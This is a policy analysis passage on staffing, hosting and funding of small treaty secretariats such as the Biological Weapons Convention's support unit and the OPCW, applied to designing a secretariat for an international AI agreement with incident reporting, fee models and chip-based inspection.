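| Non-UN centre (cluster munitions) | Relies on the centre's, a foundation under Swiss law | The centre employs the head, under its agreement with the parties | The centre | Hosting agreement four years after the treaty took effect |

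The quickest way to start is to join a body that already has an agreement with its host country. The mercury secretariat could use the agreement between Switzerland and the UN. The ISU, inside the UN's disarmament office, opened in August 2007, eight months after the parties created it. Arranging a host outside the UN can take years. The cluster munitions treaty took effect in 2010, but its parties and the demining centre had no hosting agreement until 2014, and the UN Development Programme filled in. States can plan for such a gap, as they did in the high seas treaty, which requires the UN Secretary-General to do the secretariat's work until the permanent staff start.

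An independent secretariat takes longer to arrange but gives members more control over who runs it. In the UN models, the parties have a right to be consulted about the head, usually through a small committee of delegates called a bureau. The parties to the biodiversity convention recently adopted a decision on what must happen before they consider themselves "duly consulted", which suggests that some of them found earlier consultations inadequate. The choice of head matters even more in an office of four, where the head may be the only senior person.

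Overhead is hard to compare between hosts. UN bodies usually add 13 per cent to what they spend from a trust fund. At first, this charge paid for two of the mercury treaty secretariat's twelve posts, so the treaty's parties got some of their money back. The demining centre's free support for the cluster munitions unit is proportionally larger, but it includes offices, which the UN's percentage may not. An independent body has to pay for all its own administration, which is hardest for a small one.

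A host's staff rules matter too. According to The Trench, when one of the ISU's staff is on sick or maternity leave, the unit can't hire a replacement on the same budget line or borrow from a central pool of UN staff. The cluster munitions unit paid for a temporary replacement during a sick leave in 2025. But it also had to negotiate an exemption from its hosting agreement that year before it could have its own staff appraisals and more flexible contracts, as the CCM Implementation Support Unit reported. The unit had waited eleven years for an appraisal system, so the parties should settle such things in the first agreement.

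### Protecting documents and admitting delegates

An AI secretariat would hold unpublished incident notices and perhaps companies' test results. All four secretariats in the UN comparison have immunity from lawsuits and legal protection for their archives, so the host country's police cannot search those archives. A private foundation or a national AI institute has these protections only if its government grants them. Without them, a court could order the office to hand over a confidential notice in a lawsuit against the company concerned, and companies would soon put very little in their notices.

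The host country also controls who can enter. The agreements for the seabed, climate and biodiversity secretariats require free and prompt visas, and Germany must arrange for some delegates to the climate talks to collect theirs on arrival. The seabed agreement also covers other people the authority invites. An AI agreement would need a similar clause, because many of the experts at its meetings would come from companies and testing institutes.

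Even Switzerland has had trouble as a host. In December 2018, Russia complained that Swiss authorities had searched its delegation at Geneva airport. It threatened that if this happened again, it would block decisions, stop its payments and ask for the meeting to move to another country, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2018). American and Chinese delegates would both have to feel safe bringing their papers and laptops to meetings about AI, which probably rules out both countries as hosts.

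### What the ISU's budget pays for

At first, the ISU's budget covered the salaries of three staff, $10,000 or $20,000 a year for travel, and $5,000 for office equipment, according to South Africa's *Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit* (2011), a paper for that year's Review Conference. The UN's disarmament office provided space, telephones and travel bookings for free.

The parties paid for the ISU through the bill for their meetings, so a state that missed a year's meetings paid nothing towards the staff that year. South Africa asked whether the parties could bill every state party, since the Convention does not mention an ISU. They evidently began to do so, because by 2017 the UN's accounts had a balance for each of the 178 parties. An AI agreement could avoid this question if its text named the secretariat and required the parties to pay for it.

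South Africa also complained that the parties had based the first budget on assumptions and so underestimated both the work and its cost. Delegates usually settle a secretariat's tasks in the last days of a conference, when nobody has time to estimate their cost. South Africa therefore proposed a budget for one year, during which the ISU and interested parties would plan the rest. A one-year budget would also suit an AI agreement, because the first year of incident notices should show how much work to expect.

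By 2017 the yearly budget for staff and meetings was $1,109,500. The three professional posts may have cost about $200,000 each, a plausible figure for the UN in Geneva. Salaries, travel and equipment would then have taken about $625,000, leaving about $485,000 for a five-day meeting with interpreters and translated documents, or nearly $100,000 a day.

On the same assumptions, four staff and the 18 meeting days of 2026 would cost about $2.6 million before inflation, with about two-thirds of that going on meetings. The true figure may be lower, because longer sessions probably cost less per day. Even so, governments that object to a fifth or sixth post could often pay for it by cutting a few meeting days.

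The next table shows each secretariat's core budget divided by the number of posts that budget pays for. The results include travel and other running costs as well as salaries.

| Secretariat | Core budget | Posts | Budget per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 2024 | €37.0 million | 181 | €205,000 |
| Seabed authority, 2025 | $13.1 million | 57 | $230,000 |
| Biodiversity, 2025 | $21.7 million | 87 | $249,000 |
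| Mercury, 2024 | $3.5 million | 11 | $315,000 |
| Cluster munitions, 2025 | CHF 497,000 | About 3 | CHF 166,000 |

The cluster munitions unit looks cheap partly because its host gives it so much support and the UN bills the parties separately for their formal meetings. Salaries and social charges made up 88 per cent of its 2025 budget, which also included 27,000 francs for travel and 20,000 for communications. The mercury secretariat has the highest cost per post, probably because even a small staff needs translation and expert meetings. Its budget rose by about $1.5 million, equivalent to several people's salaries, to $4.9 million in 2025, when the parties held their conference.

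### The 2017 crisis

In March 2017 the ISU had only enough money to employ its staff until the end of April. On 21 March Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which agreed on little else, wrote jointly to the other parties asking them to pay. They warned that the December meeting was also at risk, and that officials would have to decide three months ahead whether it could go ahead. The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) reproduces much of the letter and examines the accounts behind it.

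UN rules had always required officials to have cash in hand before spending it. In practice, they had renewed contracts and booked interpreters expecting governments to pay later in the year. New accounting standards and a new management system called Umoja, which the UN introduced in November 2015, ended this. Umoja also kept salaries and meetings on separate budget lines and made it very difficult to move money between them. The staff could therefore go unpaid while the account still held money for interpreters.

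At the end of February the parties owed $379,557. The shortfall for 2017 alone looked small, at about $27,000, because the UN was counting $322,767 that 26 countries had overpaid and could in principle ask for back. The United States accounted for more than three-quarters of the overpayments, so its credit was covering much of the gap that others had left.

Brazil owed $298,459, or 78.6 per cent of the total. It had failed to pay in full in every year but one since 2001, in good economic times and bad. Another 107 parties owed less than $1,000 each, including 51 that owed less than $100. Chasing these small debts would have taken a lot of staff time and raised very little.

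The letter partly worked. By the end of March the parties' net debt had halved to $188,631, and by late April the staff had contracts until the end of the year, according to The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)*. The December meeting went ahead. But Brazil's debt had not changed, and it was now larger than the parties' total net debt.

Other treaties had the same problem. The two staff who served the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also had contracts only to the end of April and wrote that collecting payments had become a major part of their work. Four weapons treaties that the UN billed for in Geneva were owed a total of $929,112, of which Brazil owed 70 per cent.

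Under the arrangement, the ISU had to obey the UN's spending rules but got few of the financial benefits of belonging to the UN. It couldn't use the UN's central reserves because the Convention is not a UN treaty, and it had no reserve of its own.

### The working capital fund

The shortage worsened before it eased. In December 2018 the Meeting of States Parties lost one of its four formal days, and delegates spent that Thursday in informal talks without interpreters. Mackby (2019) reported in *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics* that Brazil, Venezuela, Nigeria, Libya and Argentina by then owed more than three-quarters of the debt.

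Venezuela and Brazil, which both owed money, objected to calling financial stability a "prerequisite" for the Convention's sustainability, arguing that paying was only one of many obligations. The United States refused to accept Venezuela as a vice-chair, partly because of Venezuela's debt, and the meeting went ahead without any vice-chairs.

The parties did agree to create a working capital fund, a cash reserve that covers salaries and meetings when contributions are late. Mackby expected it to allow one-year staff contracts instead of shorter ones. Donations to the fund are voluntary, so it cost the debtors nothing, which is probably why the parties could reach consensus.

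Reaching Critical Will pointed out that the fund did not solve the main problem, that a few governments did not pay. A government that pays in October instead of January refills the fund, but if it never pays, the money used to cover its share is not replaced and the fund has less for next time.

Finances had improved by 2023, partly because of the fund and other measures from 2018 and partly because more governments paid. But in late September, the chair of that year's meeting wrote that a significant number of parties had still not paid for 2023 (BWPP, *Organizational, institutional and financial aspects*, 2023). UN Geneva was still publishing monthly summaries of contributions in 2025, so the public can see which governments have fallen behind.

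The cluster munitions unit has a stronger reserve. It held 574,240 francs at the end of 2025, above the 400,000 minimum that its parties set. That would have kept the unit open for about 15 months at that year's rate of spending, with no other income. But nobody has added to the reserve since 2023, so it will shrink if the unit has to use it to cover debts that governments don't repay.

### The proposed repairs

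The United Nations draft of October 2025 proposes several financial reforms, which the parties have not yet adopted. Each Review Conference would approve a five-year budget covering the yearly meetings and the next Review Conference. Governments would still receive a bill every year, with a due date. The draft would also fix the length of a Review Conference at three weeks, with one week of preparation, so treasuries could predict the largest expense.

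A five-year budget would help finance ministries plan ahead, but it would not make an unwilling government pay. Under an AI agreement, it might also commit money to the wrong work. The parties could fix the budget for core staff for several years and review the rest of the budget every year.

The draft adds a contingency of 5 per cent for unexpected costs and cash shortages. In 2017 that would have been about $55,000, or roughly a seventh of what the parties still owed. The contingency would also be part of the same bill, so governments that didn't pay the bill wouldn't fund it either. It would cover little beyond small cost increases, such as a rise in interpreters' fees.

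The most valuable proposal is to enlarge the working capital fund to cover a full year's costs. In 2017, a reserve of that size would have been nearly three times the parties' total debt. But contributions to the fund would stay voluntary, and donors who already pay their share may be reluctant to fund a reserve that mostly protects the office from others' debts. An AI agreement should collect its reserve at the start, for instance by charging each new party an extra year's contribution, spread over its first three years.

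Finally, the draft says that a party which has not met its commitments for three or more consecutive years may be offered a payment plan. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already uses such plans, and can also take away a debtor's vote. According to The Trench, there was talk in 2016 of the OPCW not hiring Brazilians until Brazil had paid. Losing a vote means little in a body that usually decides by consensus. An AI agreement could instead bar long-term debtors from chairing meetings or objecting to the budget. It should never cut off their incident notices, because that could leave hospitals or power stations without a warning.

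### Money from donors outside the treaty

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention also disagree about whose money to accept. The United States opposed letting outside donors such as the European Union pay into the planned assistance fund, while everyone else who spoke in that debate favoured a wider pool of donors. The United States did not make its concerns clear, and according to CBW Events, its policy had apparently changed.

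Some of the disagreement is about how much influence a donor should have. In February delegates discussed letting large donors observe the fund's steering group. A party would qualify by giving more than 10 per cent of the yearly target, and a donor outside the treaty by giving more than 20 per cent. Some delegates thought this would give donors too much influence, according to CBW Events, while others feared that donors would give less without it. Russia repeated its objection to observers speaking at meetings.

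In August, India suggested keeping the steering group small by letting outside donors join the larger advisory group instead. Canada and South Africa led separate talks on the fund and proposed splitting the disputed paragraph in two, but delegates did not accept the new text. The talks are due to resume at the working group's final session.

This problem would be harder for an AI agreement, because the richest outside donors would be AI companies. A clause that accepts money from any "entity" so that the European Union can contribute would also allow contributions from a developer whose models the secretariat reports on. It would be safer to list the kinds of donor that may contribute, and to treat intergovernmental organisations separately from companies. Observer seats should not depend on how much a donor gives.

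### Paying for an AI secretariat

The table compares the main sources of money for a small AI secretariat. Most offices would use more than one of them.

| Source | Stability | Independence | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Good with a large reserve | Good if no party pays too large a share | Core staff and meetings |
| Voluntary contributions from governments | Poor beyond a few years | Weaker when a few donors give most | Training, travel and short projects |
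| Host government | Good until its priorities change | Weak in a dispute that involves the host | Offices and starting costs |
| Fees that companies pay the office | Depends on a few companies | Weak | None of the core work |
| Fees that governments collect from companies | Better if the rate is fixed for several years | Fairly good | Technical reviews |
| Endowment | Very good once it is large enough | Good if donors get no later role | Alerts and records |

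Assessed contributions are the best basis for salaries, but they rarely all arrive. The cluster munitions unit billed 110 parties in 2025 and received money from 69 governments. Excluding voluntary contributions, it collected about 325,000 francs, or 65 per cent of its approved budget. Nine governments voluntarily gave another 193,000 francs, almost three-quarters of it from Sweden, Spain and Switzerland. These extra payments are largely why the unit ended the year in good financial health. The governments also disagree about what the treaty obliges them to pay.

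An AI agreement with few members would depend heavily on the largest ones for money. The United States and China together pay about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and under the same scale they would pay an even larger share of the budget of an agreement with 30 parties. Either could cripple the office by withholding a payment. A cap of, say, 15 per cent per party would raise what the others pay, but if the office cost $1 million a year, no government would pay more than $150,000.

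Donors' money is better suited to building something than to running it. In February 2026 delegates discussed funding the Biological Weapons Convention's planned online portal this way, with voluntary contributions paying to set it up and assessed contributions paying to keep it going. Donors should also cover the administrative cost of their own projects. The seabed authority has a special fund that collects these charges so that the regular budget does not subsidise donors' projects.

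A host government can provide money faster than a conference can. Germany hosts the climate secretariat and also pays a yearly contribution towards climate events held in the country. With a similar offer, an AI office could open within months. The parties to the agreement should still pay the salaries, because otherwise the host would have strong influence over the staff who handle complaints about its companies.

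### Charging the companies

Charging companies fees is appealing because they create much of the work and could easily afford a small secretariat. The climate secretariat set a precedent by collecting fees on emission-credit projects and for the system that tracked the credits. The seabed authority also charges a yearly fee to the contractors it supervises.

Both examples show the risks of funding an office through fees. The number of new emission-reduction projects fell sharply after 2012, when demand for credits collapsed, and fee income fell too. Environmental groups have accused the seabed authority of being too close to the mining contractors. Critics can blame fees for any lenient decision, even if the office does not favour the companies that pay them.

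Voluntary payments from companies may be small, and they can stop at any time. The parties to the biodiversity convention created the Cali Fund to collect money from companies that profit from genetic data, and suggested how much large companies should give. No international rule requires them to pay, and the first contributions were tiny. AI companies might be more generous, especially while governments are deciding how to regulate them, but they could stop paying as soon as the office published something they disliked.

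A fee for each new model would be easy to calculate. Reviewing the evaluations of 20 models a year would take 600 person-days, as estimated in the previous section. At $200,000 a year for each reviewer, the work would cost about $545,000 a year, or $27,000 per model. Specialists may cost more, but even several times that amount would be very small compared with the cost of training an advanced model.

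The number of models will vary, though. If developers released only ten the next year, the income would halve while any permanent reviewers still needed their full salaries. The office should therefore use the fees to pay reviewers by the day. It should also charge for every model above the agreed threshold, whether or not the review is favourable, and never let a developer choose or pay its own reviewer. Otherwise the office could resemble a credit-rating agency, which depends on fees from the companies whose bonds it rates.

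Governments should collect the fees from companies and pass the money on without earmarking it for a particular model. The secretariat would then deal with a few treasuries, and a company unhappy with a review would have to break its own country's law to withhold the fee. A government may still put pressure on the secretariat to defend its leading developer, but this would be easier to see because the government would have to refuse a payment it had promised the other parties. If fees covered no more than a third of the budget, the secretariat could survive a year without them.

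A $25 million endowment with a 4 per cent return would provide $1 million a year, enough for a core staff of four or five. Foundations, governments and even companies could contribute once and have no say afterwards. Raising that much before the office has done anything would be difficult, and a bad year in the markets could reduce the income. A $5 million fund might still pay for the on-call duty and the incident records.

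Whatever the mixture, the parties should decide in advance what the office would cut if money ran short. In 2017 the cuts depended on which budget line happened to be empty. An AI secretariat could first postpone workshops, then hold its meetings online and in fewer languages, and cut the alert line and the contact list last. Its rules should also let its head move money between budget lines for up to six months, which would have cost the ISU's parties nothing.

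## When a small secretariat is not enough

With enough money and a good mandate, four people can send reminders, forward warnings, find lawyers for a government and keep a list of outside experts. They cannot inspect sites regularly, monitor a facility around the clock, or independently establish that a government has broken an agreement. More skill or better software would not help much, because these tasks require legal powers and people in several places at once.

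### Inspections, monitoring and findings of breach

If the ISU's four staff did nothing but inspect, and made five visits a year between them, they would reach each of the 189 parties about once every 38 years. Inspections that rare would do little to deter a government with something to hide.

Continuous monitoring takes even more staff. Keeping one inspector at one gate day and night takes five people, allowing for leave. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia kept inspectors at certain missile plants day and night to check any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. The later New START treaty relied on periodic visits and data exchanges instead. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) suggests that this was partly because a permanent presence is expensive.

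Finding that a state has breached a treaty depends less on headcount. In 2018 the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, voted 82 to 24 to let its secretariat identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The team that does this had seven posts in the 2025 staffing plan, only three more than the ISU (OPCW, 2024). But it can use evidence that inspectors have collected, a laboratory with 13 posts and the organisation's own lawyers. Russia opposed the team's mandate and could have blocked it if the decision had required consensus.

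### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The OPCW checks that its members have destroyed their chemical weapons and that their chemical plants are not making new ones. Its 2025 plan had 471 posts, nearly 120 times as many as the ISU.

| Work | Posts |
|---|---|
| Inspection teams | 103 |
| Planning and equipment for inspections | 44 |
| Declarations, laboratory and investigations | 64 |
| Help for governments | 30 |
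| Servicing meetings, including translation | 38 |
| External relations | 17 |
| Senior management, legal advice, security and safety | 85 |
| Administration | 90 |

Fewer than a quarter of these people are inspectors. Another 44, counted under senior management, work on confidentiality and security, which matter a great deal to companies that let inspectors in.

The OPCW's members approved budgets of €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027, with about two-fifths for verification (OPCW, 2025). The budgets cover 210 inspections of chemical plants in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The 2026 verification budget averages about €158,000 per inspection, but it also pays for other missions. The 2027 figures may have changed, because the OPCW's Executive Council took a decision on that year's draft budget in October 2026 (CBW Events, *OPCW institutional documents*).

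Some members want more inspections than this. According to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), 241 a year was the established practice before the COVID-19 pandemic. In another statement, *Administrative and Financial Matters*, India argued that the OPCW could afford all 241 without increasing its budget in cash terms. The members also called on 32 governments to pay their overdue contributions, so a large secretariat has some of the same money problems as a small one.

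More funding cannot secure access either if a government refuses to cooperate. Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria obstructed the OPCW for years and refused a visa to one of the OPCW's leading experts. His government fell in December 2024, and the new one has cooperated. By March 2026, OPCW staff had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents, according to the transcript in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

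Even with a willing government, much of the work was practical. Syria first had to sign an agreement on the legal immunity of OPCW staff, which it did in June 2025, and both possible offices in Damascus needed major renovation (OPCW, 2025). That year, staff postponed a visit to a site with undeclared items, some of them possibly chemical weapons, because nobody could guarantee the team's safety. They made the visit after Syria supplied the missing security information in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

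The OPCW's strongest power is the challenge inspection. Any member can request an inspection of another member's site, and the inspected member gets as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Inspectors train for these missions and have to renew their certificates (OPCW, 2025), but no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The threat of inspection may deter some cheating, but governments may also hold back because they fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

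### The organisation planned in the abandoned protocol

Before the biological weapons talks collapsed in 2001, the negotiators planned a similar body. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) contains a draft of its structure, with a yearly conference of all members, a smaller executive council and a technical secretariat.

The secretariat would have processed governments' declarations. When one member accused another, staff would have assessed the request for an investigation, sent it to the council, carried out the investigation and reported back. They would also have kept a list of outside experts to join the investigation teams. Governments would have had to issue investigators' visas within 48 or 120 hours, the two options in the draft. The council could have given an offending government a deadline to correct the problem and, in grave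 cases, taken the matter directly to the UN Security Council.

The voting rules differed most from those the parties use today. If the conference could not reach consensus on a matter of substance, its president would have waited 24 hours and then called a vote, with a two-thirds majority needed to pass. One government could not have stopped the organisation from working the way Russia's objections have stopped the yearly meetings since 2023. A government two years behind with its contributions would normally have lost its vote.

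Much of this was still undecided in December 1999. The text on routine visits was in square brackets, the size of the council was blank, and there was no estimate of staff or cost, only a promise to keep staff to "the minimum necessary". We can therefore only guess whether the organisation would have grown as large as the OPCW.

### The working group on verification

The parties are now considering a much smaller step. Under the United Nations draft of October 2025, they would set up a working group on compliance and verification. The group would examine on-site and remote verification methods, mandatory declarations and rapid investigation of accusations, and consider whether to create a dedicated organisation. Its mandate would state that confidence-building measures (CBMs) "can complement but should not substitute for verification". Governments could also hold practice inspections with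 industry and report what they learned to the group.

The group would decide by consensus and report to the Review Conference after next, due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner. An inspectorate would therefore be very unlikely to open before the mid-2030s, even if nobody objected.

*The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Dutch facilitator drew on the treaty's basic prohibitions to find wording for most of the disputed parts of the mandate. Earlier that week, the United States had raised questions about the term "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification to treat all parties equally.

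The session that must settle the text opened on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Guterres pointed out that the Convention still has no way to verify compliance. He also asked states to give the planned new bodies "the people and resources they need to succeed", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

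Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Richard Guthrie writes in CBW Events that some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would serve better. He thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol could help with investigating attacks, but not with checking for secret production.

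### Whether a small unit helps or delays a larger one

Supporters of small units argue that they keep a treaty going until governments are ready for something bigger. Guthrie sees an "underlying success" in the Biological Weapons Convention because biological weapons never became widespread, and he gives the treaty much of the credit in his CBW Events reports. Little of that success can be due to the ISU, which opened 32 years after the treaty took effect.

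The ISU has a better claim to have kept the discussion going. In 2022 the parties put verification back on their agenda after 21 years, and since then their working group has needed papers, records and staff who remember earlier attempts. But the unit has never had a mandate to design inspections or test them. If the parties created an inspectorate, it would get a good contact list and reporting system from the unit, but very little knowledge of how to inspect.

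Critics can argue that such a unit lets governments appear active while they avoid verification. The timing fits this argument, since the United States rejected the protocol in 2001 and five years later accepted a three-person unit that was not allowed to judge anyone's reports. But governments had already avoided verification for decades without a unit. If the ISU were mainly an excuse, the strongest opponents of verification should have been its keenest supporters. Instead, the United States insisted on an end date, while European governments that had backed the protocol later wanted a larger unit.

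The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme is sometimes cited in this argument. Defectors exposed it, and Wasil and colleagues see the treaty's failure to detect it as a lesson about relying on what governments report about themselves. The programme predates the ISU, so it is evidence about the lack of verification rather than about small secretariats. Inspectors might not have found it before the defectors revealed it. In Iran's case, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency established that the country had broken its obligations only after an opposition group revealed its secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors may be most useful for settling suspicions that others have raised, which the ISU can't do.

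The ISU therefore seems neither to have hindered the creation of a larger body nor to have done much to prepare for one. The critics are right that a rising number of yearly reports can easily be mistaken for evidence of compliance. Governments that accept a small office as a first step should set a date for deciding on the next step, and allow the office to organise practice inspections in the meantime.

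### Research on secretariats' influence

Most studies of whether secretariats affect outcomes are about environmental treaties. *Managers of Global Change* (2009), edited by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, uses documents, interviews and a survey of experts to compare how nine international bureaucracies affected what people knew, what governments negotiated and what countries were able to carry out. Most of the bureaucracies had some influence. Expertise, leadership and working habits explained the differences in influence better than size or formal powers did.

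The secretariat for the ozone treaties is the best example of a small office with a good reputation. Steffen Bauer studied it for that book, and his *Does Bureaucracy Really Matter?* (2006) compares it with the secretariat of the UN desertification convention. The ozone office's roughly 20 staff in Nairobi knew the treaties in great detail, stayed out of public arguments and earned the trust of both rich and poor countries, so delegates often took their advice. The desertification staff campaigned more openly for their cause, and donor governments came to distrust them. The much larger climate secretariat had little independent influence, because governments had so much at stake that they controlled it tightly.

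Sikina Jinnah's *Post-Treaty Politics* (2014), which draws on interviews and observation of negotiations, concludes that secretariats matter most when governments have not yet made up their minds and nobody else can easily do the staff's job. This explanation fits the cases above fairly well. Many governments are probably still undecided about AI incident reporting, but the leading AI powers are likely to have firm views already on foreign inspection of data centres.

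This research is limited because interviewees may flatter colleagues or themselves, and because nobody can rerun a negotiation without its secretariat to see what changes. The ozone staff also worked in unusually favourable conditions. Few companies made the harmful chemicals, substitutes became available, and a separate fund helped developing countries pay for the switch.

Unlike the ISU, the ozone secretariat may also ask a government to explain figures that suggest a breach. If it gets no reply within three months, it reports the matter to the parties and informs a committee of ten of them. Governments accepted this from a small office, which suggests that they can also accept automatic questions about AI returns.

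Even so, the staff could not detect production that nobody had declared. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical whose production should have ended, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The evidence came from air-sampling stations rather than governments' reports, and emissions fell after the findings became public. A small secretariat can therefore work alongside strong monitoring if somebody else pays for the instruments. AI has no simple equivalent of an air sample, though large data centres are hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

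### Whether politics or staff is the tighter limit

A secretariat may lack both permission and people, so it helps to look at cases where it had more of one than the other.

| Case | Political agreement | Staff and money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's accusations over Ukraine, 2022 | None on any conclusion | Enough to meet the deadlines | No finding |
| Nuclear test ban | Treaty not yet in force | About 300 staff and a worldwide sensor network | Tests detected, but no on-site inspections |
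| Chemical challenge inspections | No government has asked for one | Trained inspectors available | None since 1997 |
| Syria after 2024 | New government cooperates | Mainly voluntary contributions | More than 20 locations by March 2026, with delays |
| Chemical plant inspections, 2026 | Members accept them | Budget for 210 | 31 fewer than before the pandemic |
| Biological weapons returns, 2020–24 | Many governments willing | Donors paid for training | 28 more returns a year |

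Small secretariats lack certain powers more because governments disagree than because money or staff are short. The preparatory organisation for the nuclear test ban, in Vienna, has equipment and expertise that the ISU could never afford, but it still may not send inspectors until certain governments ratify the treaty. In Syria, a change of government improved access more than extra inspectors could have.

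Once governments have agreed to a task, how much of it gets done depends on staff and money. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that new bodies under the Convention will need resources and expertise as well as political support. Political support and resources also affect each other. A government that dislikes inspections can accept them on paper and then refuse to fund them. Conversely, successful trials might persuade a doubtful government that inspectors can do their job without stealing secrets.

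### What AI inspections would demand

Proposals to limit the most powerful AI systems usually involve monitoring the specialised chips that train them. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method, in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips. The developer would have to provide records showing that each snapshot came from a permitted training run, and inspectors could check those records by repeating parts of the training.

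Inspectors might need to check only a small sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, the chance of missing it after checking *n* random chips would be 0.99 to the power *n*. Checking 230 chips would give a 90 per cent chance of catching it, however many chips the country had. For a run on 0.1 per cent of the chips, inspectors would need to check about 2,300 to have the same chance.

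The difficult part is getting a complete list of chips to sample from. One warehouse missing from the list could hide the whole training run, much as an undeclared laboratory could hide a biological weapons programme. Somebody would have to track chips from the factory, compare sales with declared data centres, and study satellite images and power use to find undeclared sites. This work would continue all year, even if inspections were rare.

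The size of the staff would depend largely on how powerful a cluster must be before it has to be declared. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an agreement that would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which can fit in two ordinary servers. A threshold of 10,000 chips would leave far fewer sites to watch, but would make it easier to cheat with several smaller clusters.

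At the OPCW's ratios, 100 data-centre inspections a year would, by a crude estimate, take about 50 inspectors, 225 posts altogether and nearly €40 million. The inspectors would need less protective equipment than the OPCW's but would probably expect higher salaries. Keeping two inspectors permanently at each of ten sites would take another 100 people. Tamper-resistant sensors could replace most of them, although specialists would have to design and test the sensors and visit when one failed.

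If only two countries were involved, they could inspect each other with national staff, as the United States and Russia did under START I and New START. A joint commission settled questions by consensus, and neither treaty needed a large international secretariat. That model might suit the United States and China, but other governments would have to trust what the two chose to tell them. Either country could also easily stop the inspections. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022, and the United States could not make it resume them.

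### Signs that an agreement has outgrown its office

Some problems require more staff, while others require powers that hiring would not provide. Outsiders could check the signs in this table if the secretariat published its records. The numbers in the table are suggestions.

| Sign | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Standard queries about returns go out more than 60 days late, two years running | More staff |
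| Urgent notices arrive outside office hours more than once a week | A permanent duty desk |
| For one model in five, the office cannot find a qualified reviewer without a conflict of interest | Permanent technical staff |
| The same unexplained gap appears in a country's returns for three years | A right to demand records or visit |
| Journalists, defectors or researchers reveal two serious undeclared incidents within five years | Independent monitoring |
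| Parties ask who is telling the truth, and the office has no authority to find out | An investigation team and a voting rule for using it |
| Parties agree to a limit that would give a secret violator a large advantage | Inspections from the day the limit takes effect |

The last sign matters most because the parties can anticipate it. A late incident report does limited harm, but a government that obeys a cap on training while a rival secretly ignores it could fall badly behind. Few governments would accept such a cap on trust, so the negotiators would have to agree on the cap and the inspectorate at the same time.

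More members or more reports are not signs of the same kind. They add routine work, which a slightly larger office can handle.

Governments are unlikely to let a secretariat expand automatically when one of these signs appears, since they would lose control of the budget. They might agree to require the head of the secretariat to publish the figures and put a proposal with its cost on the next meeting's agenda. Any government could still reject the proposal, but everyone would be able to see the evidence for it.

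## A worked design for an AI agreement secretariat

Suppose 40 states, including those with the largest AI developers, sign an agreement with four duties. Each government sends a yearly report on its laws, developers and models, using a form like the one-page return above. Each government also tells the secretariat about any serious AI incident within 72 hours of learning of it, and the secretariat forwards the notice to the other governments within a day. The parties meet twice a year for three days, and there are no inspections. The secretariat could have four, eight or fifteen people.

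### Posts and working days

| Post | Four | Eight | Fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports officer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incident officer with technical training | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Assistant for meetings and administration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Legal officer | – | 1 | 1 |
| Training officer | – | 1 | 1 |
| Technical officer who finds and briefs reviewers | – | 1 | 1 |
| Technical reviewer | – | – | 2 |
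| Duty officer | – | – | 5 |

The next table uses the same 220 working days per person as the ISU table. The agreement fixes the number of states, reports and meeting days. The other figures are assumptions, including 24 urgent incident notices and 20 new covered models a year. Some of these assumptions are higher than the ISU's equivalents because a new agreement prompts more questions and an AI return needs updating during the year.

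| Task | Assumption | Four | Eight | Fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending meetings | 6 days, four people | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Preparing and following up meetings | 8 days per meeting day | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Yearly reports | 1.5 days each, or 3.5 with analysis | 60 | 140 | 140 |
| Correspondence | 2 days per state | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Urgent notices | 6 days each, or 12 with a study of similar cases | 144 | 288 | 288 |
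| Monthly incident list and contact-point tests | 4 days a month | 48 | 48 | On duty desk |
| Weekends on call | A day off after each | 52 | 52 | – |
| Day-and-night desk | 5.5 people × 220 days | – | – | 1,210 |
| Training events | 15 days each; 6 or 20 events | 90 | 300 | 300 |
| Reviews of companies' evaluations | 10 days to arrange one, 30 to do one | – | 200 | 440 |
| Running the office | 30 days each; duty officers do theirs on shift | 120 | 240 | 300 |
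| **Total** | | **666** | **1,420** | **2,830** |
| **Available** | 220 days each | **880** | **1,760** | **3,300** |
| **Spare** | | **214** | **340** | **470** |

The eight-person office sends all 20 models to outside experts for review. The fifteen-person office reviews 12 itself and sends the other eight to outside experts, because releases tend to come close together and its reviewers will have ties to some of the companies.

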